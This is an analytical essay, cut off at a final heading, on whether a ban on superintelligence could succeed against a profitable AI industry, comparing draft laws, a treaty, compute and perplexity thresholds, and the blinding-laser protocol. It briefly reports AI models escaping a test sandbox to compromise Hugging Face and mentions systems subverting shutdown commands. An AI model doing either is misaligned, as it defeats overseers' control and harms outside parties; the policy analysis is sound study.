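# Banning superintelligence inside a profitable AI industry: what earlier caps, moratoria and bans show

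## The argument that the usual precedents mislead

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. No developer claims to have built it, though several have named it as their goal, and since 2025 a campaign has pressed governments to ban it. The campaign's central document is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with extreme risks from technology. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). About 65,000 people had signed by the time of that month's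 Future of Life Institute newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, from opposite ends of American politics, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

The prohibition is a moratorium because it comes with conditions for ending. A moratorium is a halt that governments can lift later, by date, vote or condition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the prohibition as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. In practice, a moratorium and such a requirement differ little while nobody can meet the conditions. The signatories did not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

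Definitions of the superintelligence to be banned vary. Hardin defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", while the Statement's preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to "essentially all cognitive tasks". Accounts of a bill in the US Congress also differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes it as covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes it as covering systems superior to humans in most domains. In both accounts, the bill also covers systems that could overthrow or displace the US government.

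Any such law needs a line between what it forbids and what it allows. A capability threshold draws that line by what a product can do. The idea is older than the campaign and has support inside the industry. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed international inspection above a threshold and no licences or audits below it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from late 2026, proposed a series of thresholds, with proof of safeguards required at each. Capability is hard to know before a model exists, so drafters often use a compute threshold instead, which limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. One draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), includes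 such a limit, called a "Moratorium Threshold". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP.

### The bans that campaigners cite

Supporters who argue that a prohibition is feasible mostly cite arms control. Lord Hunt, a former British health minister, pointed to a nuclear treaty of the 1980s, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty against land mines and Britain's early rules on in vitro fertilisation (Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). The fertility rules are an odd choice, since they set standards for a practice that continued. Supporters also mention the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more modest claim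 that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties provide some precedent for checking compliance.

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants AI development halted. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), he cited American and Soviet arms agreements, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the two conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. He claimed only that governments have done similar things before, and he listed three differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI. AI also becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful. And people agree that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are dangerous, but they do not yet agree that AI is.

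Scher also compared the money involved. Around the time of the Montreal Protocol, the market for chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals at issue, was on the order of $10 billion. In 2025 the shares of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, were worth $4 trillion. That is 400 times as much, but the ratio means little because it compares the size of a market with the value investors put on a company. Scher's own guess was that AI is roughly 30 times larger, with wide uncertainty.

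### The objection in three premises

Critics answered the Statement within days. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called it "well-intentioned but ultimately futile". Futility is easy to assert. A more exact complaint, and one that history can test, concerns the precedents:

1. The bans that campaigners cite fell on technologies with no commercial base, that is, no firms, investors, workers or customers who already earned from the activity or depended on it when somebody proposed the ban.
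2. Where a commercial base exists, a ban is harder to win and harder to keep.
3. A ban on superintelligence would fall on an industry that has a commercial base.

Therefore the cited bans overstate the prospects of a ban on superintelligence.

The opening premise can only be a rough generalisation, though that is enough for the argument. Chlorofluorocarbons and land mines both had manufacturers and customers. Anyone who makes the argument has to say that such cases are few, or that the industries were small or easily compensated.

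AI's commercial base is not in dispute. Dario Amodei, who profits from it as chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that the technology could earn trillions of dollars a year and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. But he has not treated restraint as hopeless since. By the end of the year he was offering legislative proposals on the pace of frontier AI, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

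### Why an industry should make a ban harder

A respected theory supports the claim that a commercial base obstructs a ban. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson set out to explain why small groups with a lot at stake often out-organise large groups whose total stake is greater. He argued that political pressure benefits everyone on the same side, including those who contributed nothing, so each possible contributor weighs the cost of contributing against only their own share of the gain. A member of a small group with a large share may find it worth funding the whole campaign, but when millions each have a tiny share, hardly anyone contributes unless the group can compel its members or offer them something extra for joining.

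An example with invented numbers illustrates the imbalance. Suppose a ban would cost five firms $2 billion a year each and spare 100 million people a harm worth $200 a year each. The public would gain $20 billion a year, twice what the firms would lose. Suppose also that $50 million of campaigning, on either side, shifts the odds of the ban by ten percentage points. A firm that paid for the whole campaign would protect an expected $200 million a year, so it would profit even if its four rivals gave nothing. The same campaign would be worth an expected $2 billion a year to the public and cost 50 cents per person. But one person's 50 cents shifts the odds by only one in a billion, which is worth a tiny fraction of a cent to that person, so a self-interested citizen would keep the money.

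Raising the stakes helps only a little. If the harm is death and a life is valued at $10 million, the 50 cents returns one cent of expected benefit to the person who spends it. A campaign about human extinction therefore still has to rely on conscience, fear for one's children or the pleasure of taking part, and people give up much less by signing a statement than by funding a lobby.

Now take the five firms away. The 100 million people are as badly organised as before, but a small charity can carry the day because nobody with $2 billion at risk turns up to oppose it. This is the advantage that an early ban enjoys, and it explains the "keep" in the second premise as well as the "win". Firms that lose a vote can go on paying for repeal every year, long after the public has moved on to something else. (There is a force in the other direction. Once a ban has held for a while, capital and workers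 go elsewhere, and the lobby for repeal shrinks with them.)

Governments have shut down profitable activities many times, which Olson's account, taken strictly, would not predict. This is partly because the firms in an industry seldom all lose from a ban. A firm that can sell a replacement may want the ban, and a firm that is behind may welcome a rule that holds the leader back.

AI companies may also weigh their own survival. Scher argued that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, would kill whoever built it along with everyone else, so owning one would not bring the kind of advantage that owning a nuclear weapon does. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as stuck in a collective action problem, in which each races because the others do. Hunt reports some evidence that executives see it this way. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,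 said at Davos in 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. A company in that position might prefer a ban that binds everybody to no ban at all. How many companies are in that position depends on what their leaders believe about the danger, and on whether they would still say so when legislators were considering a bill.

### The reply that nobody sells superintelligence

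Supporters of a ban can deny the third premise. Superintelligence does not exist yet and earns nothing, so a narrow ban would take no current sales from anyone. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that ChatGPT would not have to go away, self-driving cars could continue, and most people would notice only that their chatbot changed less often. Medical AI could have an exemption, under oversight. On this view, a superintelligence ban belongs with the early bans, and the existence of a profitable AI industry is irrelevant.

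The reply is strong, and much of the commercial opposition does fall away, since customers keep the products they use and workers who deploy those products keep their jobs. The investors and developing firms remain, because they have paid for products that do not exist yet. If each firm in the example above had a one-in-five chance of $10 billion in annual profit instead of $2 billion, its expected loss would be the same, and so would its reason to pay for a campaign. By Olson's argument, this helps the ban's supporters little, because the opponents who drop out are numerous and scattered, while those who stay are few and rich.

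The reply also depends on where the ban draws the line. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, and he wants to stop well short of the edge because nobody knows where it is. A ban on those terms would cover future models that are nowhere near superintelligent and that companies would have sold. The advocates acknowledge this. The web page with the promise to leave ChatGPT alone also states that society would miss out on new AI developments, and Scher and colleagues expect their agreement to "impose costs on industry and financial markets". So the reply is sound for a ban that covers only superintelligence, and it gets weaker the further below superintelligence the limit is set.

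### What people remember, and what they forget

Whether history supports the objection depends on which cases one counts. Campaigners naturally cite bans that succeeded, but some of those may have succeeded because nobody wanted the weapon much. If so, campaigners are crediting the treaty with an outcome that would have happened without it.

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, thinks people also make the opposite mistake. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) he argues that they remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties but pay little attention to technologies that were proposed and never built. His many examples include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, an early Soviet computer network, and American work on radiological "death dust". Maas adds that people misjudge even the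 known cases, because in hindsight they assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He admits that motives are hard to establish and that many projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, but in a few cases he finds real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion.

Maas's correction adds to the known cases of technological restraint, but it provides much less evidence about restraining an existing industry, because the deliberate abandonments he counts were mostly state projects with no customers. Maas himself lists "no intermediate profitable use cases" among the features that helped past restraint. He judges that this feature, along with control by a single institution and public aversion, is absent or weaker for AI.

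Even a complete list of successes would leave the second premise open. Suppose governments tried 40 early bans, on things nobody yet sold, and 10 held, while 2 of 5 bans on things with an industry behind them held. Early bans would then make up ten of the twelve successes, but their success rate would be 25%, compared with 40% for bans on existing industries. With other numbers, early bans could have the higher rate. Testing the premise therefore requires looking at all the restrictions imposed when an industry had something to lose, including those that failed.

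### Five questions for each case

Restrictions on profitable industries have seldom begun as outright bans. Some were output caps, such as catch quotas for whales or tonnage limits for battleships, which limit how much of a legal activity may take place. Others were phase-outs, which reduce an activity to zero or near zero on a schedule, as with ozone-depleting chemicals. Five questions make it possible to compare these restrictions with each other and with the proposals for AI.

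1. Was anyone selling the banned thing? If so, somebody had present income to defend. If not, the opposition consisted of people with hopes and investments, who may still be formidable.

2. Could lawmakers separate it from what stayed legal? A firm that loses one product and keeps the rest of its factory running has a modest grievance. Where the legal and the forbidden product come from the same machines, staff and research, regulators must watch the boundary closely or move it some way into legal territory.

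3. Was there a substitute, meaning a product that serves the same customers without the banned feature? A substitute can split an industry, because whoever makes it gains from the ban. The Future of Life Institute offers one for AI, in the form of controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy or education, though it has yet to persuade the companies that are building general systems.

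4. Did rival states have national champions in it? A national champion is a firm whose success its government treats as a national interest, so its lobby already sits inside the government. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in a technology no one can control. Hunt, who also wants a prohibition, concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage from it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

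5. Could outsiders see a breach? Where they cannot, a restriction invites leakage, the movement of the activity to places or forms that the restriction does not reach. Scher expects large AI data centres to be easy to find, since one high-end chip draws about as much power as an average home and a big centre holds tens of thousands of them. He is much less sure about small data centres, and he calls the policing of AI research one of the weak points of his plan.

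## What the proposed bans would prohibit, and which products are near the line

Three of the four proposals compared here are bans, and the fourth is a cap. The bans are the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House), the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which no government backs. The cap is OpenAI's proposal, published in a blog post on 30 November 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI would allow superintelligence but limit how far it surpasses people.

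| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Measurable line | Products already on sale | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bill (sponsors' summaries) | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could disempower humanity | None given | No exemption mentioned | Dissolution of the company; up to 20 years in prison |
| UK bill (campaigners' draft) | AI that can seriously damage UK security by defeating the state's authorities | No compute limit, though suppliers of compute must report to ministers; ministers may set thresholds for gains in skills such as hacking | No exemption | Up to life in prison; fines of £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater |
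| Draft treaty | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | 10^24 FLOP of training | Stay in use | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of illegal projects |
| OpenAI's proposal | No definition | Perplexity, with no number | Not mentioned | None |

### Where the four texts stand

Reports differ on when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September 2026, but that was the day they announced it, and that day's press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming". Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that they unveiled the bill on 23 September, and a second release described it as introduced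 "today".

The bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans controlled when it was introduced. The day before its introduction, President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also ordered federal documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If that usage spreads, any statute on superintelligence will be harder to interpret.

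The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented his bill in Britain on 8 September. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the draft with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Sobel's is a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support it but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. The bill's definition, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, matches ControlAI's draft almost word for word. The more detailed clauses discussed below come from the draft, and Sobel may have changed some of them.

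Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. OpenAI has asked other leading developers to join its commitment, but InfoCom noted that the company has not said who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

### How a few words move the line

Accounts of the American definition differ because the wording changed between the two September dates. The early summary by Sanders and Casar used "match or exceed" and "broad range of domains or tasks", and it also covered any system that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The later release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reposted, uses "exceeds" and "most domains". The sponsors may not have meant much by the difference, since their press release of 3 September already used "surpass", but a court would have to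 take it seriously.

Suppose examiners test a model in 20 fields of mental work (the numbers here are invented). It does better than a typical professional in six fields, equally well in another six and worse in eight. The early wording would make the model illegal, because it matches or exceeds humans in 12 fields, which most people would consider a broad range. The later wording would allow it, because it exceeds them in only six, well short of most fields. If the comparison were with an average adult, the same model might do better in 15 fields, which would make it illegal under both versions. Neither version specifies which humans to use for the comparison, and that choice could matter more than the change of verb.

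Some models on sale in late 2026 could plausibly fall under the early wording. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported Brockman's view that it could qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). A prosecutor would surely cite that view, because AGI usually means AI that performs at human level across cognitive work, which is close to "match" in the early wording.

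Under the later wording, probably no product on sale qualifies if the comparison is with skilled professionals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, claims "transformative capabilities" for recent models in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics, but excelling in a few fields is not the same as excelling in most domains. If the comparison is with average adults, the answer is much less certain.

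The bill's other test, the capacity to destroy or disempower humanity, is unlikely to affect a product already in public use. A third criterion seems to have changed. The 3 September release listed "subverting shutdown commands" among the abilities that would make a system illegal, but in the later release, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of such abilities. A model that resisted shutdown in a test could therefore be repaired instead of banned.

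The British draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence without comparing systems to humans. A system counts as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under this definition, a hacking program without general intelligence could qualify, but a system that surpassed every living mathematician and could do nothing else would not.

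The five verbs are joined by "or", so a system needs only one of those abilities, although the requirement of serious damage to national security still makes the definition fairly narrow. An earlier amendment that Sobel proposed, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, joined its criteria with "and", so a system would count as superintelligence only if it could autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

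In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as MeriTalk recounts. That summer's incidents give some reason to wonder whether a product on sale in late 2026 would meet the British test, but a break-in at a private company does not show that a model could defeat the police or the army. The incidents are much better evidence about the draft's lesser category of "precursor skills", which includes the ability to break into computer systems without meaningful human direction, an ability some models evidently already have.

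### What would happen to products already on sale

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is the most permissive toward existing products. It would prohibit new training runs above its limit but let people keep using existing models. The services would have to move to monitored facilities, however, because any other site could hold no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many smaller businesses and university laboratories as well as the large developers.

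The published summaries of the American bill mention no exemption for earlier products. The bill's permanent ban covers deployment as well as development, and the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A product that met the definition would therefore have to be withdrawn and destroyed. For systems below that level, the bill would pause "advanced AI development" until the department is running and has written its rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The summaries give no fixed end date for the pause, and setting up a cabinet department can take years, so most of the early commercial damage would come from the pause.

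The British draft has no transitional clause either. It would take effect three months after royal assent, after which intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system would be an offence. A minister could also order a company to stop using an otherwise lawful system if one of its precursor skills was nearing a level that posed a material risk to national security. The order could last six months, and the minister could renew it.

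The American bill would punish companies with what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to doing business. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The maximum sentence in the British draft is life imprisonment. Under that draft, a company with worldwide turnover of £20 billion could be fined £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million for every day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model and usually of the hardware behind it.

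These threats would most influence companies with a large existing business to lose. A firm with billions in lawful sales has good reason to avoid work that might fall under an unclear ban, so a vague definition would probably deter some legal work too. It would also give the firm a reasonable argument against the bill.

### What a compute threshold would do to the largest models

A compute threshold avoids arguments about what "most domains" means. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

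The limit on unmonitored chips is consistent with these thresholds. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Sixteen H100s running at half capacity would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but need roughly four years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore carry out training that requires approval but could not quickly reach the prohibited range.

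The published summaries of the American bill give no compute threshold for its pause. A natural candidate is 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. In September 2025, the largest published estimate of a single model's training compute was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times that threshold.

A limit of 10^25 FLOP would return developers to the scale of training runs in spring 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The largest model of September 2025 used 50 times as much computation, which represents about 2.4 years of growth if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year (log 50 / log 5). Developers' models would still be more capable than those of 2023, because developers have since learned to get more out of the same computation. If that efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer held to the limit could match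 the September 2025 model after about 3.6 years.

Under the treaty's limit, the gap is 500-fold, or 3.9 years of growth. A developer could close it through efficiency gains in about 5.7 years.

The choice between a limit of 10^24 FLOP and one of 10^25 matters more for smaller models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A company could legally train either model under the higher limit but neither under the lower one, so the choice determines whether a whole class of cheaper competitors can keep releasing new models.

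These figures are rough, and the first is old. Developers disclose little about their training, and Scher and colleagues could give confident estimates for only some models. If the largest runs did grow another fivefold by September 2026, they reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and matching them with 10^25 FLOP would take about five years instead of 3.6. The efficiency rate is an average of past gains, some of which may not appear in small training runs. Catching up could also take less time, because a developer can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and a limit on training does not count the operations this uses.

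This arithmetic is also why the treaty restricts research. If the restrictions cut efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the 50-fold gap would take nearly ten years to close. Scher and colleagues expect that without controls on algorithms, models trained at the limit will become more capable, "potentially much more". They say nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they chose a low limit.

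### Perplexity, the yardstick OpenAI prefers

OpenAI wants to measure the outcome of training instead of the effort put into it. Its preferred measure is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call "our closest approximation of model IQ" and would use alongside other evaluations. Pachocki had argued for this eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To measure its perplexity, testers take text that the model did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the natural logarithms of those probabilities and reverse the sign:

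log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(N)]

Here N is the number of tokens, and p(1), p(2) and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower scores are better for both. If a model gave a probability of one half to the first correct token and one eighth to the second, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely options.

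Pachocki puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. He writes that an OpenAI model began to produce "groundbreaking results" in mathematics at about 0.76. If the units have their usual meaning, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that produced the mathematics results. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

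He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He gives no number for the limit, but the range that worries him is beyond OpenAI's current models, so a limit set there would take nothing off the market.

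Perplexity misses a large part of a reasoning model's ability, as Pachocki acknowledges. Testers measure it on the base model, the product of the first and largest phase of training, by checking how well the model predicts the next token of existing text. A reasoning model gains its advantage later, when it writes out intermediate steps and builds on them. Those steps can greatly improve its answers to hard questions without changing how well it predicts existing text.

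In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score close together on this measure, though they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and reasoning, apart from one larger model. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop a little below GPT-4's score, most of that progress would still have been allowed.

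Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign add up to 100 for each. One company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, so it reports an average of 1.00 per token. The other's splits it into 125 tokens, so it reports 0.80. The second model would seem a generation ahead only because its company's software splits the passage into more tokens.

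Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested dividing by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, which would remove this problem. Companies would still have to agree on a test document. OpenAI reported scores on its internal code, which outsiders cannot normally see. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set, using the same tokens, and reported 0.819, according to Mowshowitz. InfoCom, relying on a TechCrunch report, therefore slightly overstated the case when it said that third parties could not verify the scores. Rivals can make the comparison when both cooperate, but a regulator would need to be able to make it even when a company refuses to cooperate.

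Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. If that lowest score were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about a sixth. Equal drops in score may therefore reflect very different gains in ability, which is a serious weakness in a measure meant to set successive limits.

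### Whether a ban can be narrow

The dispute over narrow bans often confuses clauses that would affect different businesses. A ban on superintelligence alone would not stop any current sales, but it would be hard to enforce in time because capabilities are hard to predict. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which score. A developer might therefore break the ban before realising it. To prevent that, a law would have to forbid activities earlier in the process, which already have customers.

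Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, offers a way to keep the ban narrow. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he objects to AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. A system with only two of these properties could stay legal, such as a scientific tool that is brilliant in one field or a general assistant that works under constant supervision. This would protect many products. However, AI companies increasingly sell agents, which are general systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and each improvement brings these products closer to having all three properties.

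The British draft also covers precursor skills, so "narrow" no longer describes it. Ministers would have to list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology. A company could keep a model that had such a skill, but it would commit an offence if it set out to improve the skill materially. The draft treats that as helping to develop superintelligence, with the same maximum sentence.

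Developers with no such aim would also be at risk. A model that becomes better at writing software will often become better at finding flaws in it. Once a precursor skill had materially improved, the draft would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, and a court would then ask whether the company had proceeded where a reasonable developer would have stopped. The draft would also require ministers to regulate abilities that are harmless in themselves but likely to carry over into a precursor skill. Coding assistants could stay on sale under these clauses, but their makers would need legal advice before each upgrade. The clause on financial resources could similarly affect agents that trade or run a business on their own.

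A ban on AI-led AI research would mainly affect the laboratories' own work. Casar said his bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, Common Dreams reported. The British draft would outlaw AI research by systems that act with "material autonomy". An engineer could still use an AI assistant if a person had specified or approved the objectives and designs before each important stage. This distinction is workable in principle, but Pachocki reports "meaningful design contributions" from AI to OpenAI's most recent models, and under such a law the company would have to show that somebody approved each contribution in advance. Development would slow, and customers would notice only a longer wait for the next model.

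Compute limits fall between these. They leave existing models on sale, along with the chips and data centres that run them, but they block the next large model whether or not it would be dangerous. The drawback is the gap between the limit and the real danger, and nobody can measure that gap. The treaty's limit was about 1/500 of the compute used in the largest known training run of 2025, and hardly anyone claims that the models of 2025 were superintelligent.

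Lawmakers can also restrict an input that has many other uses. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would have imposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Compliance would be easy to observe, but the restriction would be very broad, because builders, power companies and the customers of ordinary chatbots all depend on new capacity. The same draft quotes the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. That threshold would have affected a handful of unreleased models in 2023, but a permanent version would by now exclude nearly every leading product on the market.

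## Blinding lasers, Antarctic mining and chemical weapons: was there an industry to ban?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid something nobody has yet built. Its notes cite as a precedent the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which governments adopted in Vienna in October 1995 as an addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) called it the first ban since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets to come before a weapon's use on the battlefield. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, which had campaigned for the protocol. Although no army had used the weapon, it already had a few makers and buyers by 1995.

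### What the laser protocol forbids

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits states from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. States also may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

The protocol bans using or transferring blinding lasers, but a government may still develop, test, manufacture and store them. Doswald-Beck reports that ten states asked for a ban on production, but four objected that it would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The chairman also thought the inspections would have to be intrusive. An Austrian clause obliging states to consult each other about compliance was also dropped, mainly for lack of time.

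Article 3 exempts blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Negotiators added those words late, in informal talks, and they leave a gap in the ban. Binoculars concentrate a laser beam into the eyes of the soldier holding them, while the binoculars themselves are unharmed. Doswald-Beck argued that blinding someone this way is deliberate, so the exemption cannot cover it. The military analyst William Arkin took the opposite view in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995), writing that by the letter of the law only lasers used against the naked eye are prohibited.

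### What was on offer in 1995

Armies had been working on blinding lasers for at least 20 years. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) listed eight countries with reported research programmes and cited estimates that the United States alone had spent more than $400 million. Human Rights Watch believed no country had yet begun full-scale production, though two products were close.

The Chinese laser was already on the market. In spring 1995 the state arms maker Norinco exhibited its ZM-87 "laser disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a sales leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The device weighed about 73 pounds with its tripod, and Norinco claimed it could injure eyes at two to three kilometres and cause temporary flash blindness at ten.

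The American laser was the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). The US Army acknowledged that it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet, but classed it as a device for disabling enemy optics. According to Human Rights Watch, Lockheed Sanders won a $16.8 million contract for 50 prototypes on 31 August 1995, as part of a planned $275 million purchase of about 2,500 units. Arkin gives somewhat lower figures.

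The next day the defense secretary, William Perry, announced a policy against lasers designed to blind the unaided eye. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had worded it to protect the LCMS, since Army lawyers had concluded in 1994 that even a ban on weapons meant solely to blind would not affect the system. The suspicion was reasonable, but on 5 October, while the Vienna conference was still sitting, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme.

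So there was an industry, but a very small one. Laser Focus World's *Review and forecast of laser markets* (1998) put worldwide laser sales in 1997 at $3.22 billion. The entire planned LCMS purchase, which would have taken years, was worth about 8.5% of that year's sales.

The Pentagon kept some of the money for a low-powered successor that finds enemy optics by their reflections, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* reports that the original weapon's maker, Sanders, received the contract, a $16.8 million programme for 249 systems. Sanders had lost one order but gained another from the same customer, so it had little reason to pay for a lobbying campaign.

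The military, which would have been the customer, was also lukewarm. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers, and his deputy under-secretary for policy, Jan Lodal, saw "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. People in the laser programmes explained to Human Rights Watch that a gunner can see where a shell lands, but a laser's operator can hardly tell whether the beam has hit, or by how much it missed. The Marine Corps did want a laser weapon, ranking it fourteenth among 29 types of equipment it needed for close combat. But the United States gave up a weapon that its generals could mostly do without, so the protocol is weak evidence about giving up one they prize.

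Even the claim that the ban came before any use needs qualifying. British warships carried a laser "dazzle sight" in the early 1980s. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a 1987 CIA report claiming that Soviet forces had deliberately blinded Chinese troops in 1969 and fighters in Afghanistan after 1979, though the details remain redacted. The military historian David Isby thought the lasers the Soviets used in Afghanistan were probably ordinary rangefinders, which the later protocol did not ban.

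### How the text spared ordinary lasers

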